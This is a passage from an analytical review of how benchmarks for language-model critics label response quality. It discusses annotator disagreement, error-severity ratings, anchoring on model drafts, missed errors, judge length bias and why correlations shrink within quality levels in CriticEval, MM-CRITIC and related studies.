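At least two criteria favoured different answers in 206 of the 299 open-ended prompts and 109 of the 126 reasoning prompts. These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because Xiong and colleagues discarded pairs of answers on which three judge models agreed, then favoured pairs with conflicts. But for each prompt with a conflict, an overall preference would have hidden a choice about which criterion mattered more.

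Judging each criterion separately doesn't guarantee agreement either. For the peer reviews, the annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.94 on whether a review was hostile or unprofessional, but only 0.38 on whether it misread the paper. Annotators can recognize hostility from the review alone, but they have to check the paper to find a misreading.

### Vague descriptions of the middle levels

Marking guides usually describe the ends of a scale more clearly than the middle. In Duan and Li's annotation guide, a level 5 review has "no factual errors" and a level 1 review is "riddled with factual errors". But a level 4 review may contain "minor oversights", while a level 3 review has "minor errors in paraphrasing paper content, or signs of carelessness".

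Suppose a review states that the researchers trained a model on 80% of their data when they used 70%. An annotator could call this a minor oversight or a minor error, and the choice matters because level 4 counts as acceptable and level 3 as deficient. The two annotators disagreed about whether the review was acceptable in 14 of the 90 cases, although nobody knows how many of those disagreements came from the wording.

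The same vagueness appears in translation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), annotators marked translations on a scale from 0% to 100%. The description for 66% included "few grammar mistakes" but also allowed "some grammar mistakes or minor inconsistencies". Annotators had to decide how many mistakes counted as few, and whether two mistakes in a short sentence were worse than two in a long paragraph.

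### Disagreement about error severity

Two annotators can find the same errors and still choose different levels because they disagree about how severe the errors are. Translation researchers often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators highlight each error, name its kind and mark it as minor or major. The instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) define a minor error as style, grammar or word choice that could be better, and a major error as one that seriously changes the meaning, makes the text difficult to read or makes it less usable. A grammar mistake that makes a sentence difficult to read fits both definitions.

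A single decision about severity can change a translation's score substantially. *MQM-APE* (2024) includes the translation "Please ask, what is the order situation now?", which has two recorded errors, a major mistranslation ("Please ask") and a minor awkward phrase ("situation"). If a major error counts for five points and a minor one for one point, the penalty is 6. An annotator who found "Please ask" merely stilted would mark both errors as minor, and the penalty would drop to 2.

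Agreement under MQM is often modest, but the figures vary widely depending on what researchers compare. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) recalculated agreement for two earlier sets of English–German translations. *MQM-APE* repeats older figures from the researchers who annotated those sets. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) collected new annotations from professional translators for *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. Some of these figures use Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same form as weighted kappa but allows more than two annotators.

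| Source | What the figure measures | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* | Cohen's kappa for whole segments (2020 and 2021 sets) | 0.21 and 0.23 | – |
| *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* | Krippendorff's alpha for highlighted words (2020 and 2021 sets) | 0.46 and 0.50 | – |
| *MQM-APE* | pairwise agreement between annotators | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Song and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha for which of two translations scores better | 0.23 | 0.22 |

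None of these figures measures disagreement about severity alone, since annotators can also disagree about whether an error exists, where it starts and what kind it is. Song and colleagues come closest to separating these disagreements, but they measured only how consistent annotators were with themselves. When the same error appeared in two translations of a passage, annotators who saw one translation at a time highlighted it consistently in only 27% of cases for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. Requiring the severity to match as well lowered the figures only slightly, to 26% and 43%.

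When annotators highlighted the same words a second time, they nearly always gave them the same severity as before. They were mostly inconsistent about whether and where to mark an error. This doesn't show that different annotators would agree about severity, because each could consistently apply a different standard.

### More annotators

Averaging several annotators' ratings works well when they make independent mistakes and the response is not close to a cut-off. In the noise model, four annotators reduce the error rate for a response of quality 3 from 21% to about 1%. For a response of quality 3.8, they reduce it only from 41% to 31%, and it would take 44 annotators to bring it below 5%. Few developers would pay for that many, and it may not make sense to give a firm label to a response so close to the cut-off.

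Averaging also doesn't correct a bias that all the annotators share, and it can make the wrong label more likely. If they all score half a point too high, a single annotator mislabels the response of quality 3.8 about 65% of the time, while the average of four is wrong 77% of the time.

Different groups of graders can have different standards. Li and colleagues compared grading scales and found near-perfect reliability among people and among language models, but lower agreement between the two groups. Close agreement within a group therefore doesn't show that its marks are right.

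Some developers discard responses that annotators disagree about. Xiong and colleagues kept a judgement only if all three annotators agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie. This makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it also changes which responses remain. If we keep only the responses that two annotators place in the same level, the noise model gives these results:

| Response | Share kept | Share of kept labels that are wrong |
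|---|---|---|
| Quality 1, centre of low | 81% | 1% |
| Quality 3, centre of medium | 64% | 3% |
| Quality 3.8, medium but nearly high | 51% | 32% |

The filter removes more medium responses than low ones, so it makes the test set easier in the range where researchers most need information. The borderline responses that remain still have unreliable labels, because two annotators can easily agree on the wrong level.

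### Comparing instead of rating

An annotator who compares two responses doesn't need cut-offs. If the responses have qualities of 3 and 5, an annotator in the noise model puts them in the wrong order only about 4% of the time, even though the same annotator would mislabel the first 21% of the time and the second 11%. General leniency also cancels out, because it raises both impressions equally. Close pairs remain difficult: with a quality gap of 0.4, the order is wrong about 36% of the time. (How well critics handle such pairs is a separate matter.)

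Song and colleagues had the same three human translators judge each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. They deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality. To compare the methods, they converted the error marks into preferences and measured how well the annotators agreed under each method.

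| Method | Alpha, Chinese–English | Alpha, English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Mark errors in two, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Say which is better | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Simple comparison hardly improved agreement. Marking errors side by side helped more, especially for English–German, and it made annotators much more consistent with themselves. When two translations shared an error, they marked it consistently in 68% of cases for Chinese–English and 79% for English–German, up from 27% and 45%. Some of that gain is unsurprising, since annotators can easily mark the same error twice when both copies are on the screen. But consistency also rose by about 20 percentage points for pairs of translations the annotators had not seen together.

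Simple comparison was attractive mainly because it cost less than ordinary MQM, by about a third according to Song and colleagues' estimate. The Chinese–English agreement figures exclude everything marked by one annotator whose judgements were unusual, which left 220 of the 377 segments.

Another variant is best–worst judgement, in which an annotator sees several responses and picks the best and the worst. With four responses, those two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs, but not the middle two, which is the comparison that matters most for intermediate quality. Song and colleagues did not test this method, so their results don't show whether it improves agreement.

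Neither method produces quality levels by itself, because a ranking shows only relative quality. To get levels, a developer has to compare each response with examples that someone has already rated.

### Better instructions

Clearer wording can remove a specific misunderstanding. Davide and Collovà originally called one of their five labels "no regression", meaning that the answer was correct before they intervened. Some annotators took it to mean that the answer had not become worse, so the researchers renamed it "already correct". They also wrote three rules for settling the remaining disagreements, but the agreement figures above come from before they applied them.

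It is harder to show that more detailed instructions improve agreement in general. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* reports segment-level kappas from 0.26 to 0.54 for its own annotations and attributes the agreement to its two rounds of annotation. These kappas are higher than the 0.21 and 0.23 for the older English–German sets, but the languages and annotators were also different, so the second round may not be the cause.

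Precise rules can also lead annotators to agree on the wrong rating. "More than two errors" is easier to apply than "several errors", but annotators would then rate a response with three spelling mistakes below one with a single error that reverses its meaning.

Showing annotators suggested errors has a similar risk, because they could all repeat the mistakes of the system that suggested them. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, an automatic system highlighted errors, and annotators corrected the highlights before giving a score. They agreed more with one another, and with their own earlier scores, than annotators using the other methods did, but some of this agreement came from starting with the same suggestions.

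### Publishing every label

A developer can also keep the disagreement instead of trying to remove it. This matters because a labeling mistake looks just like a critic's mistake. If a single annotator supplied the labels, even a critic that always gave the true level would match them only 79% of the time for responses of quality 3 and 59% for quality 3.8.

Publishing every annotator's label makes the disagreement visible. In the noise model, about 59% of annotators would label the response of quality 3.8 "medium", 40% "high" and 1% "low". A researcher could then give partial credit to a critic that answered "high", or count only large departures from the annotators' labels as errors. Song and colleagues released all three annotations of each translation, and Davide and Collovà released their annotators' original labels, so other researchers can do this with both datasets.

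However, a few labels give only a rough estimate of the spread. Three annotators would all choose the same level for the response of quality 3.8 about 27% of the time, and in about a quarter of those cases that level would be wrong. The spread also cannot reveal an error that every annotator missed.

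## How are responses labelled when annotators miss the errors?

Suppose an answer is correct apart from one error that is hard to find. To label it "high" instead of "correct", an annotator has to find that error, which is the same task the critic is later tested on. If every annotator misses it, the answer is wrongly labelled "correct", and a critic that reports the error appears to have raised a false alarm. The labels are therefore least reliable for testing critics that find more errors than the annotators did.

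An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 answers, 50 are correct and 50 contain one subtle error each. Annotators find 40 of the errors, so they label 40 answers flawed and 60 correct. The table compares four critics, none of which reports an error that isn't there.

| Critic | Errors found | True accuracy | Accuracy against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 50 | 100% | 90% |
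| Finds exactly the errors that the annotators found | 40 | 90% | 100% |
| Finds 32 of the annotators' errors and 8 that they missed | 40 | 90% | 84% |
| Never reports an error | 0 | 50% | 60% |

When critics are scored against the annotators' labels, the perfect critic comes second, behind one that misses the same errors as the annotators. The middle two critics are equally good, but their scores differ by 16 points.

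Extra annotators help only if they miss different errors. If three annotators each miss a random fifth of the errors, the chance that all three miss a given error is less than 1%, but if they all miss the same fifth, three annotators find no more errors than one.

Combining labels by majority vote can discard most of the errors that annotators find. Suppose each of three annotators independently has a one-in-three chance of finding a particular error. At least one will find it 70% of the time, but at least two will find it only 26% of the time. For errors that anyone can verify once they see them, one annotator who found the error should outweigh two who didn't.

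### People correcting a model's drafts

Before building CriticEval, Lan and colleagues ran a trial in which people wrote critiques from scratch, and found that they could overlook even obvious or severe problems. Lan and colleagues give no figures, but people who miss severe problems presumably miss subtle ones too. GPT-4's critiques were more thorough, although sometimes wrong, which was one reason the team had people revise GPT-4's drafts instead.

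Cost was the other reason. Lan and colleagues estimated that writing all the critiques by hand would cost $28,864, assuming $8 per critique, the price paid for an earlier dataset called Shepherd. The work would take an estimated 1,350 hours, or about 22 minutes per critique, which implies a wage of about $21 an hour. They paid their own annotators about $5.69 an hour, and at that rate the same hours would have cost about $7,700. Both totals would be higher if several people wrote each critique.

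In CriticEval, GPT-4 received the recorded solution to mathematics and programming tasks before it drafted a critique. This is the most direct way to avoid the circularity, because the labeller has information that the critic will not have. The solution is less useful when a response reaches the right result by a bad method. The other five tasks, such as chat and translation, had no such solution.

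The annotators came from a crowdsourcing platform and trained in repeated rounds. Three to five of them labelled each score. For written critiques, a supervising annotator then combined their work, so the final critique can include an error that only one person noticed. For chat and question answering, the researchers urged annotators to check facts online, because GPT-4 sometimes invented facts or missed false claims.

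Finally, the researchers inspected a 5% sample and sent work back if its error rate was above a threshold. For 3,608 critiques, 5% is about 180. This should catch careless annotators, but inspectors can count only the errors they notice.

A published example suggests that annotators missed some errors. The reference correction for the escargot question is to soak the snails in salted water, rinse them, add garlic butter and bake them for about 15 minutes. Recipes for fresh snails normally include boiling or simmering them first, and 15 minutes in the oven suits canned snails, which are already cooked. If a test set used this recipe as a correct response, a critic that pointed out the missing step would lose a point.

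Unnoticed errors also affect the breakdown of errors by kind. Annotators could classify only the errors they knew about, so the true share of subtle errors in CriticEval's high-quality responses may be higher than the reported 48%.

Annotators revised 25% of GPT-4's feedback, 35% of its comparisons and 48% of its corrections. Lan and colleagues conclude that the feedback was the most acceptable of the three and that the corrections probably had more flaws. They may be right, but annotators can change only what they recognise as wrong. They can check a corrected calculation against the recorded answer, but a list of comments doesn't show which errors it missed. In feedback from the critics that the researchers later tested, the most common failures were missed errors and missing or poor suggestions. GPT-4's drafts may well have had the same faults.

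A developer could measure how often reviewers notice omissions by deleting the mention of a known error from some drafts and counting how many reviewers add it back.

### Agreement after reading the same draft

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's drafts inevitably influenced annotators on open-ended tasks such as chat and question answering, an effect psychologists call anchoring. They treat this as a weakness of the reference critiques, which they plan to replace when newer models write better ones. But anchoring can also affect the quality levels, because these are based on marks that GPT-4 proposed. If GPT-4 misses an error and proposes a 7, the mark stays too high unless someone finds the error and lowers it.

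Anchoring also makes agreement between annotators harder to interpret. Suppose two annotators each accept GPT-4's label unread for a random half of the drafts and judge the rest themselves. When they judge for themselves, they agree with each other half the time and with GPT-4 half the time. Both accept GPT-4's label for a quarter of the drafts, so they always agree on those, and they agree on half of the remaining drafts. Their overall agreement is therefore 62.5%, compared with 50% when both judge for themselves.

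Each of these annotators changes 25% of the drafts, but so does an annotator who reads every draft carefully and disagrees with a quarter of them. The revision rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Lan and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.79 between annotators, which they call solid agreement, but they don't specify which labels it covers. The figure matches the human average of 79 out of 100 for scoring critiques, a task in which three experts gave their own scores. If it comes from that task, GPT-4's drafts probably didn't inflate it, but it doesn't measure how well annotators agreed about the quality of responses. To measure that, a developer would need several people to label a sample of responses without seeing a draft.

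### One model as the only annotator

MM-CRITIC, the test set for tasks that combine images and text, has no human reviewers in this role. Zeng and colleagues used a single prompt to have GPT-4o produce a verdict of correct or wrong, a mark from 0 to 10, a reference critique and, where necessary, a better answer for each response.

GPT-4o also received the recorded answer, which is most useful for the 3,902 responses to closed questions, which have one right answer. The other 569 responses answer open questions, for which GPT-4o had only an example of a good answer.

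The labels seem to reflect more than GPT-4o's judgement. When Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a critic, without the recorded answers, it matched the correctness labels it had assigned only 83% of the time, while OpenAI's o4-mini matched them 90% of the time. If the labels reflected only GPT-4o's judgement, GPT-4o should have matched them most often.

However, GPT-4o produced the mark and the reference critique together, so an error it overlooked is probably reflected in neither. A critic that reports the error will disagree with the mark, and its comments will not match the reference. The judge model, GPT-4.1, can give a better critique more than the reference's 8 points, but it must first recognise that the extra error is real.

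The analysis also groups nearly correct responses with correct ones in the high level. The prompt given to GPT-4o defined marks of 0 to 3 as low quality, 4 to 7 as medium, 8 and 9 as high, and 10 as correct. In the analysis, however, medium starts at 5 and high runs from 8 to 10, so a response that GPT-4o marked 4, meaning medium, counts as low.

The check with other models covered five critics and replaced GPT-4o's reference critiques with ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The critics' ranking stayed the same with GPT-4.1 as the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places, but they had been only 0.17 points apart in the main experiment. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's writing style did not determine the ranking.

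The check didn't test the quality levels, so mislabelled responses could still distort a comparison between medium-quality and high-quality responses. It also wouldn't reveal an error that both GPT-4o and Gemini missed.

### Wrong answers in the source data

Lan and colleagues found incorrect solutions and explanations among the recorded answers in their mathematics and programming datasets. A wrong recorded answer can put a correct response at too low a level and lead GPT-4 to criticise an error that doesn't exist. A critic that rightly finds nothing wrong then loses a point. The researchers told annotators to check every question and recorded answer and exclude faulty ones, but they don't report how many the annotators excluded.

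Choosing hard questions, as CriticEval does for mathematics and programming, makes this step more important, because a model that solves a question still appears to fail it if the recorded answer is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong recorded answers, and a model solves 80% of all the questions. It will fail 196 of the 980 questions whose recorded answers are right, and appear to fail all 20 of the others. Questions with wrong recorded answers are 2% of the original collection but about 9% of the apparent failures (20 of 216).

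An annotator can exclude a question with a wrong official solution only if they understand the problem well enough to reject that solution. The wrong official answers that remain are therefore likely to be for the hardest problems.

### Labelling by survival

CriticEval and MM-CRITIC set their labels before testing any critic. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead let critics determine the labels, so an answer counts as correct unless a critic proves it wrong. They designed this method to compare models on mathematics that people can no longer check in full.

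A critic has to give specific evidence, such as a counterexample or an invalid step, that a judge can check without following the whole solution. In one example, an answer gave the formula for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm but called it the trace norm. Both norms measure the size of a mathematical operator and are calculated from numbers called its eigenvalues. For the kind of operator in the question, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and the trace norm is the sum of their absolute values. If the eigenvalues are 3 and 4, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is 5 and the trace norm is 7. To uphold the critic's objection, a judge needs only the passage with the error and the two definitions.

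If the judge is reliable, an upheld objection proves that the answer is wrong. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer with no upheld objection so far could still be wrong.

In one experiment, eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each wrote and answered one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. A question stayed in the test only if the answer from the model that wrote it survived criticism from all seven other models. Those seven then answered the question themselves, and the model that wrote it looked for errors in their answers. The question's writer and the answering model could debate an objection before the remaining models voted on it. If the vote was not unanimous, people with master's degrees or doctorates decided.

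Seven critics examined the author's answer, but only one examined each of the other answers. Of 1,897 attempts at questions kept in the test, 1,226 survived.

Some flawed answers survive because of the rules. Judges reject an objection if it is correct but very minor, such as one about inconsistent notation, or if the answer has an error but the critic misidentified it. Labelling answers by whether they survive gives only two quality levels, and the higher one can include answers that the judges know are flawed.

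Marro and colleagues also looked for wrong answers that the critics had missed. If there were many, some of the answers to the same question that no critic had proved wrong should contradict each other. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of such answers and judged 160 (4.2%) incompatible. The rate was between 14.5% and 18.3% when GPT-3.5's answers were paired with another model's, but at most 0.4% for any two of the four strongest models.

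One wrong answer can contradict several right ones, so the number of incompatible pairs can exceed the number of wrong answers. GPT-3.5 had nine incompatible pairs with each of five other models, and the same nine GPT-3.5 answers may account for all 45. Among the four strongest models, only three of 1,570 pairs were incompatible. All three involved Gemini 3 Pro, so they may come from a single wrong answer.

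An incompatible pair contains at least one wrong answer, and Marro and colleagues take the low rate among strong models as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. But the rate would also be low if strong models made the same mistakes. If four models give the same wrong answer, all six pairs of their answers are compatible, and a critic with the same misconception will accept them all.

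The comparison is also unlikely to reveal bad reasoning that leads to a true conclusion. Many of the questions require a proof, and two proofs of the same theorem rarely contradict each other, even if both have gaps. In nearly correct responses, such gaps are often the important errors.

It is also hard to judge a critic by an answer it accepted, because the answer may have been right or the critic may have missed an error. Marro and colleagues suggest that disagreements between critics could help, because if one critic proves an error in an answer that another accepted, the second must have missed it.

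Developers could use the same approach to repair an ordinary test set. When a critic reports an error that isn't in the labels, they could check the report instead of counting it as a false alarm. In the example with 100 answers, they would confirm the perfect critic's ten extra reports, and its accuracy would rise from 90% to 100%. They would have to rescore every critic with the corrected labels, and the one that missed the same errors as the annotators would fall from 100% to 90%. An answer whose error no critic reported would still count as correct.

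## How does critique quality change from poor to good responses?

Noisy labels can still support broad comparisons. Three groups of researchers have used quality levels to study where critics do best, but they reached different conclusions.

Lan and colleagues (2024) reported that critics' written comments got worse as responses got better. Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested critics on tasks that combine images and text, and found that they wrote their worst critiques of medium-quality responses and their best critiques of high-quality ones. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had five language models grade answers to questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. The graders' marks were closer to a human expert's for answers from the middle-quality model than for answers from the strongest and weakest models.

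| Test | Measure | Low or weakest | Medium | High or strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticEval (2024) | critique score, 1 to 10 | 5.14 | 4.76 | 4.66 |
| CriticEval (2024) | correlation with human marks, times 100 | 21.93 | 23.10 | 20.62 |
| CriticEval (2024) | corrections that pass | 46.04% | 40.58% | 45.19% |
| MM-CRITIC (2025) | critique score | in between | worst | best |
| Arabic test (2026) | average distance from the human score, in points (lower is better) | 12.77 | 10.05 | 12.00 |

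The CriticEval figures are averages over the critics that Lan and colleagues tested. Even across these three rows, the medium level's rank varies, coming second for written comments, first for marks and last for corrections.

### Which patterns repeat within CriticEval?

Lan and colleagues published results by quality level for both the test set and the development set of CriticEval. A pattern that depends on quality should appear in both. The next table averages the results of all the individual critics (31 to 33 for the test set and 23 to 25 for the development set, depending on the task). The test-set averages differ a little from the published averages above, presumably because the published averages cover a different selection of critics.

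| Measure | Part | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique score | test | 4.86 | 4.53 | 4.49 |
| Critique score | development | 4.43 | 4.25 | 4.19 |
| Correlation of marks | test | 19.0 | 20.7 | 15.5 |
| Correlation of marks | development | 13.6 | 17.2 | 9.9 |
| Corrections that pass | test | 39.8% | 36.4% | 39.6% |
| Corrections that pass | development | 25.8% | 33.1% | 48.2% |
| Correlation for meta-feedback | test | 24.7 | 22.0 | 26.7 |
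| Correlation for meta-feedback | development | 9.6 | 19.3 | 18.9 |

The decline in critique scores and the order of the three correlations for marks are the same in the test and development sets. The dip in corrections at the medium level is absent from the development set, where critics repaired a far larger share of the high-quality responses than of the low-quality ones. From low to medium to high quality, Mistral-7B's pass rate fell from 52% to 39% to 32% in the test set but rose from 27% to 44% to 62% in the development set. Meta-feedback, in which a model judges someone else's critique, was hardest for medium responses in one set and for low responses in the other.

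The correction rates are also weak evidence of how well critics find errors. The published rates average about 44%, which matches the figure for critics given human-reviewed feedback, so these critics evidently already knew what was wrong and only had to fix it. Pass rates cover only mathematics and programming, and a critic can pass by returning a correct answer unchanged, which is most likely at the high quality level.

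Lan and colleagues attribute the medium-level dip to complex errors, which are hard to correct and most common in medium responses. This explanation fits the test set, but it can't explain the steady rise in the development set unless the mix of errors there was very different.

### Stronger critics do worse on better responses

Critique scores decline on average from low-quality to high-quality responses, but most weaker critics show the opposite pattern. In the test set, all 17 critics with an average critique score above 4.2 scored higher on low-quality responses than on high-quality ones. Of the 16 weaker critics, 12 scored higher on high-quality responses.

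| Level | 17 stronger critics | 16 weaker critics |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.17 | 3.47 |
| Medium | 5.51 | 3.48 |
| High | 5.33 | 3.59 |
| Correct | 5.63 | 4.27 |

The development set has the same split. All ten critics that averaged above 4.2 did worse on high-quality responses than on low-quality ones, while 12 of the other 15 did better on the high-quality ones.

Better responses were harder to critique only for critics that were good enough to benefit from easy errors. A weak critic may give every response much the same vague approval, which is less often wrong when the response is good. That would explain why the weaker critics scored highest on correct responses, but nobody has checked their comments for this pattern.

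Current models are much stronger than these critics, so we can't assume they follow the same trend. The two strongest critics tested, GPT-4-turbo and GLM-4, scored 0.53 and 0.82 points lower on high-quality responses than on low-quality ones. The next three scored between 1.05 and 1.47 points lower. A good enough critic might find subtle errors nearly as often as obvious ones, which would shrink the decline again. But GPT-4 also drafted the reference critiques and judged the results, which may have raised GPT-4-turbo's scores at every level.

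### Are subtle errors the reason?

Lan and colleagues attribute the low scores on high-quality responses to subtle errors, whose share rises from 9% in low-quality responses to 48% in high-quality ones. This explanation is partly circular because their scheme defines "subtle" errors as ones that are hard to critique.

The result isn't completely circular, because people sorted the errors and models wrote the critiques. After annotating all the critiques, annotators listed the common errors in each task and divided them into the three kinds. In mathematics, for example, they counted basic arithmetic mistakes as obvious, missing key steps as complex and imprecise approximations as subtle. Models could have found the subtle errors easy, so the result gives some evidence that people and models find the same errors hard.

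Something other than subtle errors probably explains most of the fall in critique scores as response quality rises. From low to medium quality, the share of subtle errors rises by 16 percentage points and the published critique score falls by 0.38. From medium to high quality, the share rises by 23 points, but the score falls by only 0.10. If subtle errors were the main cause, the score should fall more in the second step than in the first.

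The share of obvious errors follows the scores much more closely, falling by 45 points at the first step and 9 at the second. This suggests that critics do well on obvious errors and about equally badly on complex and subtle ones. Three levels are too few to establish this, and "obvious" has the same problem as "subtle", since it is defined as easy to critique and correct.

Critiques of better responses could also score lower because there are fewer errors to find, even if every error were equally hard to find. Suppose a critic notices any given error half the time. If a response has four errors, the critic will find at least one of them 94% of the time. If the response has only one error, the critic will have nothing useful to report half the time. The critic finds half the errors on average in both cases, but a judge may be generous to a critique that names at least one real error and harsh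 to one that names none.

Missing one problem can greatly lower a critique's score, as happened with the reply about 1920s music, which counts as high-quality. Qwen-72B-Chat accepted both of the wrongly recommended pieces and suggested adding background about them and listing a few more. The suggestions were sensible in themselves, but the critique scored only 2 out of 10.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to classify errors by something other than how hard they are to critique, such as whether finding an error requires outside knowledge or how many steps separate it from the final answer. They could then compare responses that have the same number of errors but different kinds.

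### When the high level includes correct answers

MM-CRITIC's results for high-quality responses appear to contradict CriticEval's, but the two papers define "high" differently. CriticEval puts fully correct responses in a separate level. MM-CRITIC includes them in the high level, and they probably make up much of that level because most of its questions have a single right answer.

A correct answer calls for a different kind of critique. The critic doesn't have to find a hidden flaw, and it can do well by recognising that the answer is right and explaining why. (False alarms on such answers are a separate problem.)

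We can estimate the effect by merging the top two levels in CriticEval. Across all 33 critics, high responses average 4.49 and correct ones 4.97, so an equal mixture would average 4.73. Medium responses, at 4.53, would then have the lowest score, as in MM-CRITIC. The merged level would score above the low level too only if more than about 78% of its responses were correct.

This explanation doesn't work as well for the stronger critics, which are more like the ones in MM-CRITIC. For them, correct responses average 5.63, compared with 5.51 for medium responses and 6.17 for low ones. Medium would become the worst level if more than about 61% of the merged level were correct, but no mixture would make the merged level the best. The definition of "high" can therefore explain why medium responses came last in MM-CRITIC, but probably not why high-quality ones came first.

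Zeng and colleagues give the more intuitive explanation that good and bad responses have distinctive features, while mediocre ones are harder to characterise. This is plausible for a verdict on the whole response, since a critic can easily approve a right answer or reject a hopeless one. It is less convincing for detailed comments, because errors in a mediocre response should be easier to find than those in a nearly correct one.

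### Judges that favour long critiques

Both test sets use a language model to score written critiques, so a bias in the judge could look like a difference between critics. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 tended to give higher scores to critics that wrote longer critiques. It gave the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL an average score of 8.22 and the 72-billion-parameter version 6.91, a gap that Zeng and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's longer, more detailed critiques. Yet the larger model was slightly better at judging whether an answer was correct, with 83.4% accuracy against 82.9%.

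Lan and colleagues looked for the same effect in CriticEval and found almost no relationship between the average length of a critic's critiques and its score. They attribute this to their concise reference critiques, which give the judge an example of a good short critique. But MM-CRITIC also used reference critiques, so having a reference isn't enough to prevent the effect.

Neither comparison separates length from thoroughness. A long critique may score well because the judge favours long text or because it covers more errors. The human results in CriticEval have the same ambiguity. Human critiques of the test responses scored 5.61, well below GPT-4's 7.84, although the marks people gave the responses agreed slightly better with the annotated ones (68 against 64). The human critiques were shorter and more general. Wrongly criticising correct content made up a smaller share of their faults,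 but missed errors made up a larger share, so the lower score may have been deserved.

A judge's bias towards length would distort the comparison between the three quality levels only if it affected some levels more than others, which could happen if the reference critiques differ in length. For example, a reference critique of a bad response might list eight faults, while one of a correct response might need only two sentences. If a critic always writes 300 words, its critique will be about as long as the first reference and much longer than the second. A judge that rewards length would then favour the critic mainly at the high level, even if the critic found no more errors there.

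Critique length could have contributed to the high scores at the top level in MM-CRITIC, but the paper's length comparison averages each critic's critiques across all quality levels. A direct test would be to add sentences that contain no new information to the same critiques and have the judge score them again. If scores rose more for critiques of high-quality responses, length would explain part of the pattern.

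### Why correlations shrink within a level

The correlation between critics' marks and human marks depends on how much the responses at a given quality level differ from one another, though it seems to avoid the problem of a biased judge.

Critics' marks had a slightly higher rank correlation with people's marks on medium-quality responses than on low-quality ones. This surprised Lan and colleagues, who had expected critics to do best on low-quality responses. They attribute the result to people often giving very bad responses a mark near 1, while critics gave higher marks. But higher marks alone can't lower a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the marks.

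Ties are a more likely cause. Suppose people give eight bad responses a 1 and two slightly better ones a 2. A critic gives four of the eight a 2, the other four a 3, and both of the better responses a 4. It ranks the two better responses highest, but its correlation is only about 0.75 because it distinguishes between responses that people rated equally. If it had given all eight a 3, it would have been at least as generous, but its correlation would have been 1.

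More generally, a correlation shrinks when the responses are close together in quality. Suppose a critic's mark rises steadily with quality, apart from random errors that are equally large at every level. Let r be its correlation over all responses, and let u be the spread of quality within one level divided by the spread over all responses. The part of its marks that reflects quality shrinks with u, while the random part stays the same. The correlation within the level is therefore

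r_level = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If r is 0.64 and the spread within a level is a third of the whole, the top of the fraction is 0.213 and the bottom is 0.797, so the correlation drops to about 0.27. The critic is exactly as accurate as before, but the differences it has to detect are smaller. (The formula is for the ordinary Pearson correlation. Spearman correlations shrink in a similar way, though not by exactly the same amount.)

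GPT-4's overall correlation in CriticEval was 0.64, and its correlations within the low, medium and high quality levels were 0.54, 0.62 and 0.50. The levels must therefore be much wider than a third of the whole quality range, which makes sense because CriticEval chose them relative to the other responses to each query.

Restricted range isn't the only influence on these correlations. If it were, GPT-4's correlation for medium responses would imply that their spread was about 96% of the overall spread, while GPT-3.5-turbo's drop from 0.51 overall to 0.37 for medium responses would imply only 65%. Both critics marked the same responses, so the two figures can't both be right. Chance may account for some of the difference, or the critics' random errors may vary with quality.

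The averages are even harder to interpret. Critics' correlations averaged 35.75 over all levels, but about 22 within each level. The formula could explain the whole drop if the spread within a level were about 59% of the total. But Lan and colleagues don't say whether they combined the nine tasks before calculating these correlations. The nine per-task correlations they report average only 23.4, not 35.75, so they probably ranked responses from all the tasks together.

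Combining tasks can raise a correlation even if a critic can't rank the responses within any of them. Suppose mathematics answers are usually bad and chat replies are usually good. A critic that gives every mathematics answer a 2 and every chat reply a 5 doesn't separate better responses from worse ones within either task, but its scores will correlate with quality over the combined set. The drop from 36 to 22 may therefore reflect both the narrower range and the way the tasks were combined.

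Comparing levels with each other is fairer, assuming the same method was used for each. The published averages differ by 2.5 points or less between levels. That is very small, given that Lan and colleagues mark even an overall correlation of 14, for Qwen-14B-Chat, as not statistically significant. Averaging over many critics removes some of the noise, but they all evaluated the same responses, so an unusual set of responses would affect the whole average.

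In the development set, correlation was also highest at the medium level and lowest at the high level, so the order may not be due to chance. We would need to know how much the human marks vary at each level to tell whether the order reflects critics' ability.

### A middle-quality model without middling answers

The Arabic study used much newer models but gave them an easier task than finding errors. Abdoli and colleagues wrote 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, each with a marking rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Muse Spark and Grok 4.3 answered them, and a native speaker graded each of the 302 answers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen Plus and Grok 4.3 then graded the answers using the same rubrics, without seeing the human grades. No model graded answers from its own provider.

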